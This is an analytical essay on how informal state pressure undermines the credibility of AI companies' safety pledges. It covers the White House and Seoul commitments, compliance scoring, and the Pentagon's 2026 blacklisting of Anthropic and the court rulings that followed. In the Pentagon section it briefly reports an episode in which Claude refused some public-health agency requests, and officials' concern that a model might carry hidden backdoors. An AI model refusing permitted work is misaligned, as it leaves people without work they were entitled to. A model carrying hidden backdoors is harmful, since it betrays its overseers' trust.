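# How informal state pressure on AI companies affects which safety promises can be believed

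## Safety promises, state pressure and what makes a promise believable

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each publishes safety commitments, which are promises about how it will test, secure, limit, release or report on its models. Governments also make demands of these companies, often through a contract, a private call or a threat instead of a law. Someone reading a safety commitment can see which company made it, but usually can't see the official who may later ask the company to bend it.

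### What frontier developers promise

The most common promise is to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before customers get it. Developers also promise to limit what customers may do. Anthropic, for example, excluded two uses when it offered its Claude models to the US government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists them as mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Some companies say they will pause training or release if tests find an ability that their safeguards cannot contain. They also promise to report serious incidents and to secure the model's weights, the file of numbers that holds what the model has learned and that a thief could copy.

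Many of these promises are conditional. OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for a model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and requires stronger controls for any model that crosses one. Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in 2026 when it gave Mythos, a model strong at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected companies and organisations instead of releasing it generally. Governments have also asked for promises. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* records that the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments on safety before release, cybersecurity and transparent reporting, and that the British government secured an agreement to test models before launch.

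Outsiders must take most of an AI company's safety promises on trust, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. Its staff choose the tests, run them, decide whether the results cross a threshold they set themselves, and write the public summary. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale and compare this year's policy with last year's, but they cannot see tests the company ran and did not report, clauses in confidential contracts, or thefts that nobody disclosed. Incident reporting is the hardest to check, because the absence of a report could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody disclosed it.

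Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the party making it does not control. One method is a third-party audit, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines a company's practices. A promise is credible when outsiders have good reason to expect the company to keep it. An unverified promise can still be credible, but only if breaking it would hurt the company, be difficult or be likely to attract notice, however sincere the company was when it published the promise.

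### Informal leverage and its channels

Informal leverage is a state's ability to change a company's conduct without a published rule that applies to everyone. Jawboning is a narrower term for when an official presses a private company to do something the official has not ordered and may have no power to order. Some channels of informal leverage leave more written records than others.

- Procurement: a government can make its custom depend on a company's terms, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on military use.
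- Release approval: a US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government 30 days' access to their strongest models before wider release. The scheme is voluntary, though The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects it.
- Export controls: in June 2026 the US government used them to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models, a step that, according to the Cato Institute (2026), the White House had not previously treated as a possible policy tool.
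- Private requests: two former members of Facebook's policy team, writing for the Knight Institute (2023), described how often they had been on the receiving end: "Repeatedly. Routinely."
- Equity and board rights: a state that owns shares can vote them. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in stakes in the leading AI companies.
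- Licences: Brendan Carr, who chairs the agency that licenses American broadcasters, warned that companies could act over a remark by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel or expect "additional work" from the agency, as Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, recounts.
- Pressure on executives: after meeting the heads of the television networks in 1970, an aide to President Nixon reported that they were "very much afraid of us". In China, Communist Party committees inside companies give officials a standing route to managers.

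Two of these channels, export controls and licences, are formal legal powers. They become informal pressure whenever officials use them without published standards, because the company then has to guess what the official wants, as it would after a threatening phone call. With a published rule, the company can know when it has done enough.

The June 2026 order shows how few clear standards a company may have to rely on. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* explains that the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified benchmarking process. Developers then work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access, but the order doesn't define that phrase or set how long the early period lasts. The export controls on Anthropic also lacked clear standards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand,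 and the Cato Institute found that the government's later justification rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. The Cato Institute also relays doubts about whether Congress and the agencies meant these export rules to cover AI models. Cato is a libertarian think tank, so its verdict of "a licensing system in disguise" is unsurprising, but its politics don't explain the missing standards. The Cairo Review, which thinks closer state involvement is likely in any case, also couldn't determine who had the authority to decide whether a model should be released.

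Informal state pressure is not inherently improper. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, sharply criticizes coercive pressure but accepts that some official pressure keeps powerful companies responsive to public concerns. How pressure affects a safety promise depends on whether it pushes the company toward keeping the promise or breaking it.

### Enforcing, overriding and concealing

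State pressure can enforce a promise. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold them to an earlier agreement not to raise prices. The episode made "jawboning" a political word. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) describes a quiet version of this in AI. The big companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. They believe that anything alarming would reach the president and Congress and bring formal restrictions, so they try to show products that look reasonably safe. If that account is right, officials give some backing to a promise to test even without a formal rule, but only as long as they care more about safety than about getting the model quickly.

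Pressure can also lead a company to break a promise without changing the published text. Eyes Up, a phone app for sharing videos of US immigration agents, passed Apple's review in August 2025. Around October 2, Apple removed it after receiving "information" from law enforcement, citing a guideline against defamatory or "mean-spirited" content. Apple had known the app's purpose when it approved it, and the change since then was that officials had contacted the company.

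The third possibility is that the state conceals a breach. A gag order, which legally bans revealing that a government demand exists, does so directly. Classification could do so as a side effect. If secret government tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold in its developer's own policy, the developer might have no lawful way to publish that fact. Government access before release might therefore enforce the promise to test while also keeping the result secret.

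When a company fights an override, it issues press statements and files court papers, but a successful concealment leaves no public record until somebody leaks it. Lakier argues that jawboning generally is so much easier to hide than formal action that nobody can say much that is definitive about its scale. Any collection of known cases will therefore over-represent those in which a company resisted or an official boasted.

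### Promises that someone else can countermand

The theory of credible commitment concerns why anybody should believe a promise that the promiser may later want to break. Part of the answer comes from bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes his idea that a bargainer's power over an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself, so weakness is often a strength and giving up the option to retreat can be an asset. A shopkeeper, for example, can avoid pressure to lower a price by having no way to lower it.

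This suggests a test of an AI developer's safety promise, which is whether the company could truthfully tell an official that it is unable to grant an exception. It could say so if it had written a limit on use into signed contracts with heavy penalties, or had given an outside body a veto over release. A company that has only made its promise in a blog post can't give that answer, because everyone knows it can edit the post.

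The other half concerns rulers. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and argued that its new institutions let the government commit credibly to upholding property rights. Before then, wealthy subjects had to worry that the crown could confiscate their property. Their opening argument, which PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* reproduces, is that the same rule works very differently when the sovereign can readily revise it than when the sovereign cannot. On this view, a parliament or court that can stop a king reassures a lender far more than the king's good intentions do.

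Even if a developer binds itself as firmly as Schelling recommended, its safety promise will still fail if its government can undo the commitment. A government's assurance that it will leave the company alone is no easier to believe than any other ruler's promise. Anthropic said that officials had assured it that its model was safe, but the export controls came anyway. Outsiders judging a safety commitment therefore have to ask what the company would lose by breaking it and what the state would lose by making the company break it.

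Discretion also has drawbacks for the state. Lenders can refuse to lend to a king who confiscates, and The Cairo Review sees a parallel in AI, where every expansion of Washington's discretionary leverage makes open-source models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to users who fear sudden intervention. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a lender knows when a payment is missed, but the public may never learn that a company skipped a test or hid a theft, and nobody is penalized for a broken promise that goes unnoticed.

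### Persuasion and coercion in American law

One might expect American courts to restrain a government that privately pressures companies. They would rely on the First Amendment, whose protection of speech is fairly strong on paper.

In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the actions of a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books or prosecute booksellers. The record showed that the commission sent notices on official stationery that named "objectionable" publications, thanked the distributor in advance for its cooperation, and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police. One distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, pulled the books after receiving at least 35 notices, usually followed soon afterwards by a visit from an officer asking what it had done about them. The state argued that the commission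 had only given advice. The Court agreed that ignoring the notices would have broken no law, but held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 and offered to take less interest in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not act in a way that, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech,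 even if they present the threat as an inducement. Judges look at the official's authority, the wording of the communication and the company's reaction.

Lakier reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule that makes even a feeble or unsuccessful attempt at coercion unlawful. Many lower courts had not gone that far, and some had asked whether the threat was strong enough to overwhelm the company. Lakier concedes that lower courts may read the decision differently.

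Such a case can fail before a court decides its merits. Less than a month after *Vullo*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that two states and five social-media users lacked standing, the right to bring the suit at all. They said that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. They needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's speech on it. But the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun doing so before most of the officials' contacts with them. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show a substantial risk that it would happen again.

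The companies face no such hurdle, but they hardly ever sue. The Court observed in 1963 that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. Lakier adds that the agencies applying the pressure can also approve mergers, open tax audits and launch investigations, so suing is a bad choice for a company even when the law is on its side. The people whose speech was removed could sue instead, but they seldom know that an official was involved. The gun group could make some of its allegations only because a confidential source had talked. No statute lets victims recover damages for First Amendment violations by federal officials, as one does for violations by state officials.

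In April 2026, in a rare success against informal state pressure, the developer of Eyes Up and the organiser of a Facebook group that tracked immigration agents persuaded a federal judge that they were likely to win against the former attorney general, Pam Bondi, and the former homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains why the judge accepted the link to government. Facebook and Apple had each reviewed the material and allowed it, but removed it as soon as officials contacted them, and the officials then took public credit. Goldman's tone is openly hostile to the administration, but he makes a sound legal observation that officials usually know better than to publicise such pressure. Even this success may gain the plaintiffs little, because the judge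 cannot make Apple or Facebook restore what they removed.

Two other developments in 2026 affect AI companies, though not very much so far. Lawfare reports that *Murthy* was settled on March 23. The resulting decree, quoted by the Louisiana Attorney General's office, bars three federal health and cybersecurity bodies from threatening social-media companies by "formal or informal" action unless the law authorises it. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department are not among the three. In June, Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced a bill that does cover providers of AI systems. Calvert explains that it would let victims sue for damages even when the attempted coercion failed, and would require officials to log certain contacts with companies on a public website. The log might matter more than the lawsuits, since it would not depend on a company choosing to sue.

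These cases protect speech, so they may not cover every kind of pressure on AI companies. An official who threatens a company to keep it quiet about a safety incident is suppressing speech in a fairly ordinary sense. An official who demands early access to a model, or wants a limit on military use dropped from a contract, may press just as hard without affecting speech in any way a court would recognise. Lakier notes that no court has yet decided whether officials may coerce a company into *spreading* a message, a question that a demand for public reassurance would raise.

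### What silence is worth

Because so little state pressure surfaces in court, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own statements. In most quarters, a company that promised to report serious incidents will have reported none. Outsiders can work out how reassuring that is if they make some assumptions.

Suppose a serious incident has a 20% chance of happening in any quarter, and the company never reports an incident that did not happen. Of 1,000 such quarters, about 200 contain an incident and 800 do not. The figures are invented, and only the reporting rate differs between the two columns.

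| | Company reports 90% of incidents | Company reports 30% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters with a reported incident | 180 | 60 |
| Quarters with an unreported incident | 20 | 140 |
| Quarters with no incident | 800 | 800 |
| All silent quarters | 820 | 940 |
| Chance that a silent quarter hides an incident | 20 ÷ 820 = 2.4% | 140 ÷ 940 = 14.9% |

If *p* is the chance of an incident in a quarter and *r* is the share of incidents the company reports, then the chance that a quarter with no report had an incident is *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *pr*). If the company reports nothing, this chance is still *p*, so silence carries no information. When *p* is 20%, state pressure that cuts reporting from 90% to 30% makes a quarter with no report about six times as likely to have had an incident, although the models are no more dangerous than before.

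If the quarters are independent, the chance that four quarters without a reported incident conceal at least one is 9.4% when the company reports 90% of its incidents and 47.5% when it reports 30%.

The calculations so far assume that outsiders know which column applies, but when pressure is informal they generally don't. Suppose they think it equally likely that the company is free to report and that officials are pressuring it. After a silent quarter, they would then put the chance of a hidden incident at 9.1% (80 cases in 880, averaging the two columns). They would apply that figure even to a company under no pressure, for which the correct figure is 2.4%. The company can't correct them by denying the pressure, because a company under pressure would issue the same denial. A long clean record makes outsiders more likely to suspect pressure, because silence is slightly more common under pressure.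 Each silent quarter multiplies the odds of pressure by 940 ÷ 820, so after four of them the outsiders' estimate of the probability of pressure rises from 50% to 63%.

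## The White House and Seoul pledges of 2023 and 2024

The mildest way for a government to steer an AI company is to ask it for a promise. The White House did this in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments did it together in 2024. Neither set of promises carried a penalty for breaking it.

### How the White House obtained its pledges

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to, in the White House's words, "underscore their responsibility". On July 21, those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, announced eight commitments at the White House. The official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), stresses that the companies chose to make them. The administration also said there that it was drafting an executive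 order, would pursue legislation and would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

The fact sheet attaches no penalty to a refusal, so the request looks like persuasion rather than the kind of coercion the Supreme Court described in *Vullo*. Still, the companies knew that rules were coming and that the people asking for promises would help write those rules.

The companies promised to test their models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and to help outsiders find and report flaws. The other four commitments, on public trust, were to mark AI-generated content, publish what each system can and cannot do, research harms such as bias, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

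Signing the White House pledges required little change from the companies. A briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), observes that many AI companies already practised red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the pledges did not cover. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

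### What happened when the administration changed

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. No clause tied the commitments to a particular president, and after the November 2024 election several companies said that nothing had changed. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but he did not undo the commitments, which were separate from the order.

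Within weeks, however, Anthropic had removed the 2023 pledges from its website without announcing it. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, noticed the removal, and TechCrunch reported it in a story that also appears as All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. A few hours after the story ran, Anthropic told TechCrunch that it remained committed to the pledges and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Its co-founder Jack Clark also said the company would honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

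None of this reporting shows that an official asked for the deletion, which may have been a clumsy website edit. But Anthropic was seeking or already held government contracts, and a company that wanted to please the new administration could have made the same edit and given the same explanation. The watchdog could catch the change only because Anthropic had a page listing its commitments, which Wang and colleagues recommend for the other signatories. A company without such a page could have dropped the pledges without anyone noticing.

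### Scoring the White House signatories

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledges. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only evidence that the 16 companies had published themselves by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

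The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway.

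Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper elsewhere gives 23%, because one of its charts shows full marks for the data company Palantir, which the text lists among the zeros.) The next lowest averages were 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% for red-teaming, the promise most directly about dangerous models. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but this overstates the industry's performance because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

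The study acknowledges one large limitation. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have broken the promise or kept it without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The scores therefore measure disclosure. If a government persuaded a company to disclose less, the company's score would fall even if its conduct stayed the same.

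The eight zeros for outside reporting are much stronger evidence of inaction than the eleven zeros for weight security. A company has good reasons to hide how it guards its model weights, because a detailed description could help a thief. But it has no obvious reason to hide a reward for reporting flaws, since a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports. The eight companies that scored zero on outside reporting therefore probably did little about it.

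The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never said how much was enough.

### The Seoul commitments and the home government

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

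The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them. The signatories promised to explain publicly any later change in their approach. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also restates the substance of all eight White House commitments. Nine companies signed both documents, so by the time Trump took office they had made much the same promises to two other governments.

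Under Clause VII, companies must be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, unless the added danger or the loss of business secrets would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies judge for themselves what is disproportionate under the text. They should still share the withheld details "as appropriate" with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters.

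There is a sensible case for telling governments more than the public. Belfield (2025) suggests in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that a company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government exactly which security level it has reached and how. Officials could also compare what a company predicted about a model before training with what it found afterwards.

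But the government may want to use the model itself. If a developer privately reported that a new model had crossed its threshold for cyberattack ability, officials could use the evidence to insist that the developer hold the model back, or they could ask the developer to give the model to the government's own hackers.

Officials could also intervene earlier, when companies set their thresholds. Under the Seoul text, companies should define these with input from their home governments "as appropriate", so an official could ask for a higher threshold that the model would never cross. Clause VIII partly remedies this by requiring companies to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks and checking compliance. A company that fully honoured the clause would reveal the official's role, but the public might get only a general statement that the company "consults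 government".

Britain and South Korea obtained the Seoul promises, but the details that companies withhold from the public would mostly go to other governments. South Korea is home to Naver and Samsung, and Britain has only Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. Most of the best-known signatories have the US government as their home government. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government. Both had agreements that let a federal testing institute examine their models.

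Neither set of pledges did much for employees who might object. The Seoul text does not protect employees who report a breach. The White House commitments included a general promise to empower trust and safety teams, but only Google and Inflection received credit for it. Anthropic describes an anonymous channel through which staff can report violations of its own safety policy, with a promise of no retaliation. This channel is company policy, and the public does not learn what staff report through such a channel.

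### How many Seoul signatories complied

The deadline was February 2025. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release from the group that later caught Anthropic's deletion, said that most of the sixteen companies had missed at least part of what they promised. Four more companies joined the commitments, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight without one, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, and so were IBM, Samsung and Mistral.

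At the start of 2026, 60% of the signatories had published a framework, but fewer had published what they promised. METR checked each framework for particular elements. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had all three of the elements that matter most here: thresholds for dangerous abilities, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development.

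Even a complete framework can be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

Some of the firmer promises have since become weaker. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. All four are among the six companies with the fullest frameworks. The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk, and its reviewers largely share its worries, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new policies.

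The Seoul commitments let a company revise its framework as long as it explains the change and its reasons. How useful this requirement is depends on the explanation. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, for instance, it announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), however, it did not mention that it had removed a specific promise to delete model weights.

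### Whether the pledges were empty

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives voluntary commitments a failing grade for accountability because no outside body can make a company justify its decisions or punish it for bad ones. Rost made the ratings alone and accepts that another analyst might disagree on borderline cases, but the accountability rating doesn't seem borderline. By Schelling's standard, a company that signed at Seoul had hardly bound itself.

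Yet the pledges changed what companies published. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that the Seoul text drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The other nine companies published theirs after the summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of all frameworks dated from 2025, the year of the deadline. Some of those companies might have written one anyway, but the timing suggests the promise helped.

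Lawmakers then drew on the frameworks. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice asks for similar risk thresholds. The pledges' own contribution is harder to judge, because lawmakers could have copied the three earliest frameworks without any summit. Still, it is easier to require something of a whole industry once twelve companies are already doing it, so the pledges were fairly useful as a basis for law even though they were weak as promises.

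The draft's faults also carried over into law, since a legal duty to follow one's own framework requires little if the framework is vague. Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary promises separate. Anthropic now publishes one framework to comply with California's law and other regulations, and a separate policy that it describes as voluntary. It can presumably loosen the voluntary policy without changing the compliance framework.

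## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic with heavy penalties for keeping its promise to limit military use, and within days it imposed several of them. On the day of the threat, Anthropic published a new safety policy that withdrew its commitment to hold back models when its safeguards were not ready. Despite the timing, most of the evidence suggests that the government's pressure did not cause this withdrawal.

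### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and rests largely on undisputed facts.

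Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software itself picks a target and launches the strike. Both limits existed only as written terms, since Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and has no technical means of enforcing them.

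In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. That objection might no longer apply as models improve. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought AI makes possible kinds of spying on Americans that existing law was not written to address. A Pentagon promise to obey the law could not resolve this second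 objection, because he thought the law allowed too much.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because they treated the company as both a danger to military systems and essential to them. They were also far more open than the "thinly veiled" threats the Supreme Court described in *Bantam Books*.

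Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

### The blacklisting

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that order.

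The formal findings came afterwards, on March 3, when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers government information technology more broadly. Companies can challenge a section 4713 decision only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

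Michael finished a four-page memorandum on March 2, three days after the public announcements, and it was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here," which looks more like bargaining than fear of sabotage.

Agencies including the Treasury and NASA stopped using Claude within about a week. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon.

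### The government's case

Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance", but the government also had a serious argument that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Voters can hold them accountable for the conduct of a war, which they can't do with a software company's executives. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to the local radio station WFMD. The particular limits may hardly have mattered to the Pentagon, which objected to a supplier having the final say. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

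Michael also raised operational concerns in his memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He also feared that the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had later questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a live military operation. The government also cited an episode in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency.

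The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the most defensible version of the argument. The institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit case, argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical tool creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage, because a commander can't wait for a company to respond in the middle of an operation.

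In court, Anthropic answered the claim about disabling Claude with evidence that a model on the Pentagon's systems is static, and that the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested and approved it. The government offered nothing to rebut this and instead raised a smaller concern, that a future model might arrive with hidden changes that testing would miss. That could happen, but the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this way than any other opaque AI model.

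The other episodes have more substance, although each has an innocent explanation. Anthropic had offered the phone call as a way to relax its limits. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Even so, a military buyer could reasonably prefer a different supplier because of these episodes. The Pentagon was free to choose one. According to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, it used a rarely invoked statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

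### What the San Francisco court decided

On March 26, the San Francisco judge suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that she rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On August 27, she issued a final ruling in Anthropic's favor on nearly all its claims.

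The most important claim was retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Much of the evidence came from Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that Anthropic's risk level rose because it was using the talks for public relations and acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work.

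The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. The judge disagreed, partly because the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, in which case signing would not have protected the company. This part of the ruling seems weaker than the rest, because Hegseth had told Anthropic on February 24 that signing would protect it. His ultimatum suggests that refusing the terms was enough to bring some punishment. But it doesn't explain why the punishment extended to agencies with no military role and to private business unrelated to defence, and the judge's reading of the motive is more persuasive on that point.

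She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations before the ban. Given that chance, the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how its technology works.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The judge read this as covering secret acts such as inserting malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth was also supposed to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the judge found only boilerplate on this point.

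### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The Washington court, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went on. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing the military's choice of AI supplier during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex.

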